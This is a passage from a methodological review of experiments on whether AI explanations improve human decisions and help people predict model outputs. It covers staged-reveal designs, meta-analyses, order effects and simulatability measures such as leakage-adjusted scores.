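| Answer and confidence | 84.2% | 26.9% |
| With highlighted words | 87.0% | 14.8% |
| With training examples | 86.3% | 15.4% |

Overall performance was nearly the same in the three groups. Based on the table, explanations appear to have led people to agree with the model more, whether it was right or wrong, as in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues. But the model made few errors, and each figure in the last column is probably based on fewer than 30 answers.

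The groups also differed in ways other than their explanations. Only people with explanations answered each question a second time, so a second look at the agreement may have had some effect. Everyone could view the model's answer, but people without explanations revealed it in just over half of the cases. The confidence score may have been less useful than Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues intended, because later in the work they found no correlation between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

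The experiment by Warren and colleagues, which forms a chapter of Sun's thesis, controlled confidence more tightly. Everyone saw the model's verdict, the two source documents, and the model's certainty as a percentage. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, while another read reasons for the model's level of certainty, such as a conflict between the documents. The table shows how often each group chose to use the model's prediction instead of doing more research.

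| Explanation | Used right predictions | Used wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

The differences between the groups were not statistically significant (F(2,205) = 1.825, p = .164), and the explanations didn't detectably change how well people told right predictions from wrong ones. Warren and colleagues had expected explanations of uncertainty to reduce over-reliance, but the results were only slightly in that direction.

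They conclude that explanations don't necessarily cause over-reliance when people can see the evidence. That is a fair reading of the averages, but the study was small for this purpose. Each group without uncertainty explanations gave 276 answers where the prediction was wrong, so even if those answers were independent, explaining the verdict could have raised over-reliance by as much as 12 points or lowered it by as much as 4. Everyone also had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show whether seeing the evidence prevented over-reliance.

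### What the meta-analyses found

A single experiment of this size can easily miss a modest effect, so it helps to combine several. Meta-analyses do this with the standardised mean difference, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, a standardised difference of 0.1 is 1.2 points.

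*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence...* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) combined 11 comparisons between people who saw predictions with explanations and people who saw predictions alone. The average difference in accuracy was 0.07 in favour of explanations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.30. Results varied a good deal between studies, and the estimated range for the true effect in a new study was −0.59 to 0.74. The average is therefore a poor guide to what any particular explanation will do.

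*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) made the same type of comparison with far more data, from 7,706 participants. (XAI stands for explainable AI.) The average difference was 0.09, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.16, which is statistically significant but tiny. Predictions and explanations together improved accuracy by 0.52 compared with no help, so most of the benefit seems to come from the predictions.

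Even the small advantage of explanations may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study for flaws such as unclear randomisation or selective reporting. The average difference was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, but only 0.05 and not significant in those with a low risk. The type of explanation made no clear difference. The average difference was 0.11 for highlighted features, 0.07 for similar examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, which describe how a case would have to change to get a different prediction.

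*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compares people with AI help to people alone and AI alone across 106 experiments. People with AI help did better than people alone, but on average worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone. Whether the AI provided an explanation did not significantly affect either result. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may want to pay less attention to explanations. This is weaker evidence against explanations than Haag's because it partly compares experiments that also differ in their tasks, models and participants.

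Marusich and colleagues had 80 people for each type of explanation, so the 95% interval for the difference between two types extends about 0.3 standard deviations on either side of the estimate. Their result is as consistent with Haag's average of 0.09 as with no effect. An experiment would need about 1,900 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.09.

Average accuracy can also hide a change in reliance, because the gains from following right predictions more often can cancel out the losses from following wrong ones more often. Comparing predictions plus explanations with predictions alone also can't separate the effect of having an explanation from the effect of its content.

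### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

The average effect may instead be weak because most of these studies tested explanations that couldn't have helped. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking the model's answer take less effort than doing the task. On this view, people who accept a model's answer without checking it are often making a sensible choice about effort.

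Suppose an annotator values a correct answer at 10 cents, and the model is right 80% of the time. Accepting its label without checking is worth 8 cents to her on average. If she works through the case herself, she is right 95% of the time, but the effort is equivalent to losing 2 cents, which leaves 7.5. So she accepts the label. Now suppose an explanation lets her reach the same 95% accuracy with only half a cent of effort. Checking is then worth 9 cents, so she checks and catches most of the model's errors. If checking the explanation takes as much effort as working through the case, she has no reason to read it.

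A line drawn through a maze is a useful explanation because following it to the exit is much quicker than finding the way yourself. The explanations in several of the experiments above didn't make the predictions easier to check in this way. A heatmap over someone's wrinkles doesn't make it easier to verify that she is 52, and a rationale about a student's study time can't confirm that he passed. The account therefore predicts the weak results of Chu, Marusich and their colleagues. Explanations did help in an experiment with logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, which the next section describes.

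The two studies with documents are harder to reconcile with it. Highlights didn't detectably improve people's decisions, even though they should make it quicker to find the relevant clause in a long agreement, and some participants in a follow-up by Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues said they did.

In the fact-checking experiment, 83% of people without an explanation opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of people with one. The explanations apparently saved effort, but people responded by reading less and were no better at rejecting wrong predictions. Reading an explanation may have felt like checking the answer, even though the explanation always supported the model's verdict.

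To test the account directly, researchers would have to measure how much effort checking takes instead of assuming it. They could time one group solving the cases and another verifying answers with the explanation, then see whether over-reliance drops most where the explanation saves the most time.

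## Revealing the prediction and the explanation in stages

Most of the experiments so far compare groups of people who see different displays. Researchers can also show one person the prediction and the explanation for the same case one after the other, and record how the answer changes. In a staged reveal, each case goes as follows:

1. The annotator sees the case without any of the model's output and gives a first answer.
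2. She sees the model's prediction and gives a second answer, which may be the same as the first.
3. She sees the explanation as well and gives a final answer.

Researchers often ask how confident she is at each stage too. If A1, A2 and A3 are people's average accuracy at the three stages, the differences between them should estimate these effects:

| Difference | Intended estimate |
|---|---|
| A2 − A1 | Prediction alone |
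| A3 − A2 | Explanation given the prediction |
| A3 − A1 | Both together |

The stages correspond to the blind, prediction-only and combined conditions of the two-by-two design. Without an explanation-only stage, this procedure can't measure the effect of the explanation alone or its interaction with the prediction.

Revealing the two in stages helps mainly because each person is their own control, so differences in ability between people mostly cancel out. Suppose accuracy scores have a standard deviation of 12 points and a correlation of 0.8 between two stages. With 50 people, the standard error of the difference between stages is 12 × √(2 × 0.2 / 50), or about 1.1 points. Comparing two separate groups of 50 would give a standard error of 12 × √(2 / 50), or 2.4 points.

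Researchers can also see when a person's first answer differed from the model's prediction. These are the informative cases, and the switch rate is the share of them in which the person adopts the prediction. For numerical answers, researchers can calculate the weight of advice instead.

### What else changes between stages

People's answers may change between stages for reasons other than the prediction and the explanation, such as having another chance to think. They may notice something they missed, or take the repeated question as a hint that they were wrong. The most important remedy is to have a randomly chosen group go through the third stage without an explanation. Suppose accuracy rises from 70% to 75% among people who see the explanation, and from 70% to 73% in the group that only answers again. The explanation then accounts for 2 of the 5 points. The effect of the prediction needs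 the same check, with a group that answers the case twice without any help.

In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (Chae, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 179 people accepted or rejected four loan applications, once before and once after seeing an explanation. An AI's prediction was visible from the start. No group decided twice without an explanation, which would have shown the effect of a second look alone. Participants who saw counterfactuals made 0.31 more correct decisions out of four the second time (p = .002). Another group saw if-then rules and gained only 0.05, so a second look may have helped little by itself, unless the rules did some harm that cancelled out its benefit. But a rough calculation from the published figures gives p ≈ .10 for the difference between these two groups, so the evidence that counterfactuals did more than a second look would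 have done is weak.

People may also feel committed to an answer they have just given, which would make the prediction look less influential than it is. Researchers can avoid this by collecting the unaided answers earlier. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), participants first judged 16 cases alone and saw the AI's predictions and explanations in a later phase. The researchers could still tell where each person had initially disagreed with the AI. People may remember their earlier answers, though, so a longer gap may be better, such as the two weeks or more in the pathology study by Rosbach and colleagues.

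The fixed order of the stages is another limitation. Because the prediction always comes before the explanation, any overlap between their effects counts as an effect of the prediction. Researchers can measure how much the order matters by randomly assigning some people to see the explanation first, provided the explanation doesn't reveal the prediction.

Finally, a staged reveal changes the task. An ordinary labelling tool shows everything at once, so people may use the explanation while forming an opinion. In a staged reveal, they have already formed one and may read the explanation only to settle a disagreement. Comparing their final answers with those of a group that sees everything at once and answers once shows whether staging changes the answers. It also helps to detect the effects of commitment.

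A study with all of these checks on the explanation would have four groups:

| Group | First answer | Second answer | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged reveal | Case only | Prediction added | Explanation added |
| Extra stage | Case only | Prediction added | Nothing added |
| Reversed order | Case only | Explanation added | Prediction added |
| All at once | None | None | Case, prediction and explanation |

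Researchers who can make only one addition to the staged reveal should add the extra-stage group, because without it they can't attribute a change at the third stage to the explanation.

### More confidence without more accuracy

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran a staged reveal with 27 master's students, then two experiments with separate groups. In each visual puzzle, the students had to work out the rule behind a grid of shapes and choose the missing panel from eight options. Each student completed two blocks of up to eight puzzles. In one block, Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied the predictions and written rationales. In the other, the predictions came from DCNet, a neural network trained on such puzzles, with heatmaps of the areas that most affected its output. The screen showed the AI's past accuracy as about 76%.

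| | Before AI | After prediction | After explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The prediction improved accuracy (p < .001), but the explanation made no detectable difference to it (p = .960). Confidence stayed about the same after the prediction and rose after the explanation (p = .010).

The study had no group that answered a third time without seeing an explanation, so the rise in confidence may have come from considering the same puzzle again. Repetition is a harder way to explain the flat accuracy, since another chance to think would probably help more than harm. But students may have felt committed to their second answers, which could have hidden a benefit from the explanations. With only 27 students, the study could also have missed a modest effect.

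The averages also depend on an unusual stopping rule. A block ended once a student's first answers had differed from the AI's predictions four times. Cohen and colleagues analysed 206 such disagreements. When the AI was right, 64.8% of answers were correct after the prediction and 62.0% after the explanation. When the AI was wrong, 33.7% were correct after each.

These percentages imply that the AI was right in 108 of the disagreements and wrong in 98. Combining the two groups gives an accuracy of 50.0% after the prediction and 48.5% after the explanation, almost the same as the overall results. The overall results therefore probably cover only the disagreements. The gain from the prediction would be smaller across all puzzles, because a prediction that matches someone's first answer rarely changes it.

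If the 37.0% covers the same cases, it also doesn't show a large drop in accuracy when the AI was wrong. Everyone who disagreed with a correct prediction was wrong at first, so all the correct first answers must have come from the 98 cases where the AI was wrong. Students would have been right in about three quarters of those cases before they saw the prediction, and in only a third afterwards. This is an inference from the published figures, but it shows why a staged study should report the results of every stage separately for right and wrong predictions.

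Recording first answers also let Cohen and colleagues examine who followed the AI. Students who disagreed with it adopted its answer 81.8% of the time when their initial confidence was 1 out of 5, and 35.9% when it was 5. Following the AI mainly when unsure is sensible if people's confidence reflects how often they are right.

### The same question with separate groups

In the second experiment, Cohen and colleagues randomly divided 100 students into five groups of 20. Each student solved ten difficult puzzles of the same kind and answered each one only once, so commitment to an earlier answer and extra chances to think couldn't affect the results. Students without AI were right 24.6% of the time. The other four groups saw the model's prediction, either alone or with a rationale, a heatmap, or the model's probabilities for all eight options. Their accuracy ranged from 53.5% to 60.5%, with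 no significant differences between these four groups.

Here, as in the staged study, predictions helped and explanations added no detectable accuracy. But with 20 people per group, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 0.9 standard deviations or larger, ten times the average effect of explanations in Haag's meta-analysis. Cohen and colleagues did no power analysis in advance.

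The groups also got their predictions from different models. Claude made all the predictions for the group with rationales, DCNet made them for the groups with heatmaps and probabilities, and the prediction-only group saw five from each model. The researchers selected the puzzles separately for each condition so that the AI was right on exactly six of the ten. Claude's mistakes may have been easier or harder to spot than DCNet's, so comparing the rationale group with the prediction-only group doesn't isolate the effect of the rationales.

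The third experiment had a very different result. Eighty students, again in groups of 20, answered ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT. All groups saw predictions from ChatGPT-5, which was right on six. One group saw only the predictions, a second also saw rationales by the same model, a third also saw explanations by human experts, and a fourth also saw the model's stated probabilities. In the table, "recovery" is the share of wrong predictions that people replaced with the correct answer.

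| Shown with the prediction | Accuracy | Agreement with right predictions | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Model's rationale | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Expert explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

The rationales raised accuracy by 24 points, and only the group that saw them did better than the model's own 60% accuracy. People with rationales followed more of the right predictions and corrected more of the wrong ones, so they weren't just agreeing with the model more often. This fits Vasconcelos and colleagues' idea that an explanation helps when it makes an answer easier to check. The researchers asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two about each of the four options. If people saw all of these, they could also compare the reasons for different answers, much as Miller recommends.

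The reported size of this effect may be unreliable. Cohen and colleagues give the same test result, H(3) = 22.30, for both accuracy and recovery. Two outcomes are very unlikely to produce the same statistic, so one of the two figures is probably a copying error. The evidence for higher accuracy doesn't depend on this number, because the rationale group was also significantly more accurate than each of the other groups in separate comparisons (p < .001). The evidence on recovery is weaker. The percentages correspond to students correcting 38 of 80 wrong predictions with rationales and 22 of 80 without, and each student contributed four of those answers.

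No group answered the LSAT questions without AI, so the experiment can't show whether the predictions helped. If students could have answered 55% of the questions alone, the bare predictions lowered their accuracy, and part of the 24-point gain only made up for that loss. The experiment also can't show why rationales worked here but not on the puzzles, because the model, the explanations and the type of question all changed. Cohen and colleagues suggest that words are a natural way to explain a verbal argument but are hard to translate back into a grid of shapes.

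### A first answer followed by a random explanation

Researchers can keep the first answer and still compare separate groups. In this hybrid design, everyone answers alone, is randomly assigned to see the prediction with or without an explanation, and then answers again. Both groups get the same number of chances to think, so an extra chance can't account for a difference between them. Researchers also know who disagreed with the prediction at first. They need the random assignment to separate the explanation's effect from the prediction's. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people also answered before and after advice, but they saw the prediction and explanation together, so the change in their answers measures only the joint effect.

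*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) used the hybrid design to study student dropout. The analysis covers 283 people, who each used a table of grades, family background and debts to judge whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out. The AI was right about 73% of the time. It either gave no explanation or showed the features that had supposedly mattered most, as coloured highlights in the table, as a bar chart or as a paragraph of text.

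People who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 42.9% of the time. Compared with no explanation, the estimated odds of switching were 1.5 times as high with highlights, 4.9 times with the bar chart and 6.5 times with the text. The estimate for highlights wasn't statistically significant, and the other two are very imprecise, with a 95% interval for the text from 2.0 to 21.7. The estimate for text also applies only to people with no experience of AI, and the statistical model's coefficients imply odds about 1.8 times as high for those with experience.

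The text didn't help inexperienced people tell when the AI was right. When they disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 76.7% of the time if it was right and 73.3% of the time if it was wrong. Experienced people switched 51.1% of the time if it was right and 36.9% if it was wrong.

Spillner and colleagues didn't randomly assign participants across all four groups together. They collected the groups with no explanation and with highlights in a first round, using AI answers they had chosen in advance. The bar-chart and text groups came from a second round, with new participants, a real model and an extra attention check. The large effects come from comparing people across the two rounds, so the new model or the new participants could be partly responsible. Comparing highlights with no explanation within the first round avoids this problem, and it shows no detectable effect.

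The hybrid design also gives everyone the same number of chances to think, but people still spend different amounts of time on them. They took about four times as long over their second answer with the text as with no explanation, and about twice as long with highlights. A minimum viewing time for everyone, or a placebo text, would help make these times more equal.

People also took about half as long when the AI agreed with them. In the second round, the researchers hid an instruction in the explanation for a case where everyone already agreed with the AI, and 87% of the people shown it missed it. An explanation can't have much effect on people who don't read it, so the average effect over all cases may be a poor measure of the effect when people disagree with the model.

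### Who goes first

Researchers can test whether giving a first answer changes the result by comparing people who answer before seeing the AI's output with people who see it immediately. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues did this in *Who Goes First?* (2022) with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start, and eight saw it only after making a provisional diagnosis. The AI gave a confidence score for every finding and flagged those that scored at least 60%.

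Radiologists agreed with the AI on 91% of findings when they saw its output immediately and 89% when they diagnosed first. Most findings were absent and easy to agree on, so the ones the AI flagged are more informative. Radiologists marked 71% of these as present when they saw the flags immediately and 65% when they diagnosed first. The evidence for this difference is modest (one-sided p = .07).

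The cut-off at 60% provides another test, because findings just above and just below it should be similar except for the flag. The share of findings that radiologists marked as present jumped by 24 percentage points at the cut-off when they saw the flags immediately, and by 11 points when they diagnosed first. Those who diagnosed first made almost all their decisions before seeing any flags, so most of the 11 points probably reflects real differences between the findings. The 13-point gap between the groups is therefore a better estimate of the flags' effect than the 24-point jump.

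The radiologists who diagnosed first changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional decisions, or about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that reopening a finished diagnosis takes effort, like returning to a task after an interruption. Measured only by these revisions, the AI's influence would have seemed negligible, but it was visible in the group that saw the AI's output immediately.

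The student dropout task gave the opposite result. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe et al., 2026) compared answering first with seeing the prediction immediately, each with and without highlights. Answering first raised the odds of accepting a wrong prediction by about 58% (p = .001). The two groups that answered first are the same sizes as the first-round groups in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, so the papers probably share those participants and shouldn't count as independent evidence.

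Participants in this study switched in 35% of disagreements, compared with about 5% for the radiologists. Most of the participants were not experts, and they had only one quick decision to reconsider, which may have made switching easier. Researchers therefore can't assume that giving a first answer always weakens the AI's influence, or correct for its effect with a fixed adjustment.

Answering first also changed the apparent effect of explanations on trust. Among people who saw the prediction immediately, average trust on a five-point questionnaire was 3.25 without highlights and 3.09 with them. Among people who answered first, it was 3.20 without highlights and 3.34 with them. The highlights had no detectable effect on reliance in either procedure, but a researcher who used only one procedure could have drawn the wrong conclusion about trust in the other.

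### Early errors and first impressions

The order of the cases also matters, because people form an opinion of the model as they go. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI*. In the study, 110 university students used a video search tool to check whether kitchen staff followed rules such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. The tool recognised some foods and actions well and others badly. Half of the students started with rules that exposed its weaknesses, and the other half started with rules that showed its strengths. Some students in each half also saw explanations of the search results.

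Students who saw the tool's weaknesses first made fewer errors in checking the rules, but later underestimated how well the tool recognised the things it was good at. Explanations didn't detectably reduce errors or remove the effect of the order. They made students more confident about predicting the tool's output, but students with and without explanations both predicted about 60% of it correctly. Students here anchored on their first impression of the tool rather than on its answer to a particular case, so this effect can add to or offset the effect of an individual prediction.

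Larger experiments found much smaller effects. Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*, showed 713 people blurred photographs with a box that supposedly marked where an AI had detected a face. People had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. In the first experiment, the box was right in 60% of the 40 photographs for everyone, but its errors came mostly early for some people, mostly late for others, and evenly throughout for the rest.

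People placed the box about equally well in all three groups. On difficult photographs where the AI's box was wrong, people's final boxes overlapped with the AI's by an average of 19% when most of its errors came early, and 24% in the other two groups. So early errors made people slightly less inclined to accept a wrong box, but only when the right answer was hard to see. In the second experiment, the AI's accuracy in the first session differed between groups. People then read that the AI had been updated, and its earlier accuracy had no detectable effect on how much they agreed with it in the next session.

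Pesenti and colleagues point out that the students in the kitchen study chose which videos to inspect and couldn't correct the tool's output. Checking a box around a face is much easier than searching through videos, so the people checking boxes had less need to rely on their impression of the model. Order effects may therefore be larger in labelling tasks where checking is slow. Giving each person the cases in a different random order takes almost no effort and prevents a cluster of early errors from affecting one group more than another.

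Random order doesn't prevent the kind of carry-over that Vicente and Matute found. In a staged reveal, the model's output on earlier cases may influence people's "unaided" answers to later ones, and people may put less effort into those answers because they know help is coming. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic help, of which only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes over repeated use.

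One proposed design assigns some people to have help from a model throughout, some to have none, and others to start or stop at different times. Comparing people who have just lost the help with people who never had it shows how past exposure affects unaided decisions. A simple version for a staged reveal has a separate group judge the same cases without ever seeing the model's output. If the staged group's first answers move toward the model's hidden predictions over time more than the separate group's answers do, the first stage is no longer a blind condition.

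## Testing whether explanations help people predict the model

Most of the experiments so far tested whether explanations help people judge the truth. In a simulation task, people instead try to predict the model's output, and researchers have to design the test so that people can't score well without learning anything about the model.

### Forward and counterfactual simulation

In forward simulation, people see a new input and guess the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input and the model's output for it, then guess the output for an edited version of the input.

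*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of counterfactual simulation. Asked whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca, GPT-4 answered "yes" and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. The explanation was sensible, but it gave readers the wrong idea of how the model behaves. Anyone who read it would expect GPT-4 to also answer "yes" when asked whether it is hard to find pork belly there, but it answered "no".

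The simplest forward test asks people to guess the model's output for an input while showing them an explanation of that same input, which often gives the answer away. For example, the popular method LIME lists the words that pushed the output one way or the other, and its usual display includes the model's predicted probability, so people can get the output right by reading a number. The guessing check for explanation-only conditions measures how often this happens. Researchers can avoid most of the problem by explaining some inputs and testing people on others, or by using the counterfactual test.

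In the counterfactual test, everyone has to see the model's original output, whether or not they also see an explanation. It then doesn't matter if the explanation reveals that output. The original output is also an anchor, because people can guess that the model will give the same answer again. If the model keeps its answer on 80% of the edited inputs, people who always guess this will be right 80% of the time without any explanation. If only the people with explanations saw the original output, its effect on their accuracy would look like an effect of the explanation.

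Chen and colleagues always gave people an explanation. People's guesses matched the model's answers about 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, but we can't tell how well they would have done with only the original answer. In a separate check, the researchers made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, and the rate of matching guesses fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. So the content of an explanation strongly affects what people expect, but the result doesn't show that a genuine explanation is better than none.

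Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, used language models as the guessers and measured anchoring by the share of guesses that repeated the original answer. Explanations of GPT-4's answers usually lowered this share. On follow-up questions written by language models, it fell by 20 to 30 percentage points when GPT-4's original answer was false.

Repeating a false answer isn't necessarily a mistake in a simulation task, though. A model may stick to its false answer, and someone who expects this is right. To measure anchoring in the strict sense, researchers can subtract how often the model really repeats itself:

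excess repetition = share of guesses that repeat the original output − share of new outputs that repeat it

If people repeat the original answer in 85% of their guesses and the model repeats it 70% of the time, the gap is 15 percentage points. An explanation that reduces anchoring should bring that gap closer to zero.

### The standard controls

Most later simulation studies borrow from Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, who combined four controls:

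1. **Separate items.** In the forward test, people see explanations for one set of inputs and guess the outputs for another. In the counterfactual test, the explanation belongs to the original input and the guess to the edited one.
2. **A baseline of unexplained examples.** People first see the same examples and outputs without explanations, because examples alone can teach them how the model behaves.
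3. **Balance by model correctness.** The model is right on half of the test inputs and wrong on the other half, so someone who always guesses the true label scores 50%.
4. **Forced answers.** People have to guess every time. Otherwise, an explanation method that applies to only a few inputs could score well on those few. Chen and colleagues, for example, scored only the follow-up questions for which people thought the explanation implied an answer, which were between 53% and 59% of the questions that GPT models generated for one dataset.

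Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some took part twice, which gave 39 usable tests and 2,166 guesses. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and guessed its outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations added and guessed again for the same inputs. In the counterfactual test, they guessed the model's outputs for edited inputs, first without and then with explanations of the model's outputs on the original inputs. Half of the edits changed the model's output, so always repeating the original output would have scored 50%.

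Each student saw one of five kinds of explanation. LIME gave weights for the most influential words or features. Anchor gave a rule, such as that the output is nearly guaranteed when a certain word is present. The prototype method showed a similar training example, and the decision boundary method showed a series of small edits that would flip the output. The composite combined all four. The table shows how much the percentage of correct guesses changed after students saw the explanations. The first two columns and the last two divide the same guesses in different ways.

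| Explanation | Film reviews | Income | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of the 20 changes were statistically significant: LIME on income (p = .014) and prototypes in the counterfactual test (p = .032). With 20 comparisons, about one would reach p < .05 by chance even if no explanation worked, so the evidence for these two is weak. The evidence against the others is also weak, because there were only about four tests for each combination of method and dataset, and the 95% intervals extend 8 to 13 points on either side of the estimates.

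Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, but their students also saw the examples and test inputs a second time. A control group that repeated both rounds without explanations would have shown how much of any improvement came from practice. The extra-stage group in a staged reveal serves the same purpose.

One test item shows why even a good explanation of one input may not help people predict the output for the next. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as the condition for that rating. In the edited version, "teary" replaced "bittersweet", so the rule no longer applied, and the model's output changed to negative. Students had seen explanations of various kinds, but only 7 of their 13 guesses about the new output were right.

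The students also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. Higher ratings were not detectably associated with more accurate guesses. For film reviews, the 95% interval for the change in accuracy when the rating rose from 4 to 5 ran from a drop of 2.9 percentage points to a gain of 5.2. Asking people whether they understand a model is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether they can predict it.

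### Adjusting the score for leakage

Sometimes researchers want to test people on the explained input itself, for example because they want to score a large collection of existing rationales. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* proposes a score for this situation. A simulator, which can be a person or another model, guesses each output three times: from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. The gain on a case is

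gain = (1 if right from both, otherwise 0) − (1 if right from the input alone, otherwise 0)

A case counts as leaking if the simulator guesses the output correctly from the explanation alone. The score, abbreviated LAS, is the average of the two groups' mean gains:

LAS = ½ × (mean gain on leaking cases + mean gain on non-leaking cases)

In this invented example, 90 of 100 explanations leak.

| | Cases | Right from input alone | Right from both | Mean gain |
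|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 90 | 60 | 87 | +30 points |
| Non-leaking | 10 | 6 | 4 | −20 points |
| All | 100 | 66 | 91 | +25 points |

The raw gain is 25 points, but LAS is only (30 − 20) / 2 = 5 points. The explanations raised the simulator's accuracy where they gave the answer away and lowered it elsewhere. The original work found a similar result for one explanation system. The simulator correctly guessed 93.7% of that system's outputs on a dataset of sentence pairs, but the LAS was −15.8 points.

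The main objection to LAS is that half of its weight may fall on only a few cases. If the simulator had been right on one more of the ten non-leaking cases above, the raw gain would have risen by 1 point, but LAS would have doubled to 10. One of the datasets of human-written explanations has a leakage rate of 97%, so only about 30 cases in every 1,000 don't leak. If gains on single cases have a standard deviation of 0.5, those 30 cases alone give LAS a standard error of about 4.6 points.

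The leakage test is also crude. When there are only two labels, failing to guess the right one from the explanation means guessing the wrong one, so the non-leaking group contains misleading explanations as well as neutral ones. Lucky guesses also put some neutral explanations in the leaking group. Replacing the yes-or-no test with finer levels of leakage typically changed the published scores by less than a point, so these errors may matter little in practice.

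A larger concern is that leakage depends on the simulator. The researchers acted as the simulator on 600 cases and could infer the output from 87 of the 214 explanations that their model had classed as non-leaking. Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022) object in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* that the same explanation can score differently with a different simulator. They also note that the wording alone can leak the label, since "A is not a B" usually accompanies a contradiction.

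Their alternative needs no simulator. Suppose a model classifies the sentence "The dog is barking at the girl" as supported by a picture, and its explanation is that a dog is an animal. Their method changes the sentence to "The animal is barking at the girl" and checks whether the model still classifies it as supported. This tests whether the model behaves consistently with its explanation, but not whether people can use the explanation to predict the model.

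### Belief bias

People can also score well on a simulation task by guessing the correct answer. Suppose a model is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, a person who knows nothing about the model is right on 95%, and their errors are independent. If she always gives her own answer as her prediction, she will match the model 86% of the time (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05), but only 5% of the time on the questions the model gets wrong. A high average score therefore doesn't show that a person can anticipate the model's mistakes.

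González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, connect this with belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by how believable it is rather than by its logic. Balancing the test inputs by correctness keeps this tendency from improving people's predictions, but they may still rely on it. González and colleagues therefore added a model whose behavior people wouldn't expect. Given a question and a passage, it picks the first place in the passage where the last word of the question occurs. They compared it with a good question-answering model and tested both on passages with an added sentence designed to mislead machines but not people.

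The researchers recruited 123 crowdworkers, who selected the words they thought the model would give as its answer and then saw its real answer. Some saw only the question and passage. Others also saw the ten words with the highest importance scores. These scores were calculated either from plain gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each word, or from a refinement called integrated gradients. The table shows how often people guessed the model's answer, excluding each person's first 15 questions.

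| Model and passages | No highlights | Integrated gradients | Plain gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good model, ordinary passages | 45% | 84% | 79% |
| Good model, misleading passages | 38% | 52% | 49% |
| Odd model, ordinary passages | 16% | 58% | 69% |
| Odd model, misleading passages | 12% | 63% | 72% |

Without highlights, people trying to predict the odd model gave the true answer to 48% of the ordinary questions, three times as often as they gave the model's answer. Seeing the model's actual answer after every question did not help them discover its simple rule. A study with only the good model would have ranked integrated gradients above plain gradients, but plain gradients did better for the odd model.

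The same thing happened when 48 other workers looked at highlights from two models and chose the better model. Plain gradients and integrated gradients both worked when the good model was compared with the odd model. When it was compared with a mediocre model, people chose correctly 85% of the time with plain gradients and 52% with integrated gradients.

González and colleagues showed highlights for the test questions themselves, so leakage is a serious problem. They argue that explaining only separate examples, as Hase and Bansal did in their forward test, makes the model too hard to learn. But the highlights often mark the words the model selected, so people may have learned simply to choose among the highlighted words. The reversed ranking could then mean that plain gradients mark the odd model's answer more clearly, without helping people understand the model better. Using an odd model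 controls for belief bias, but controlling for leakage still requires separate items or a counterfactual test.

### Language models' explanations of themselves

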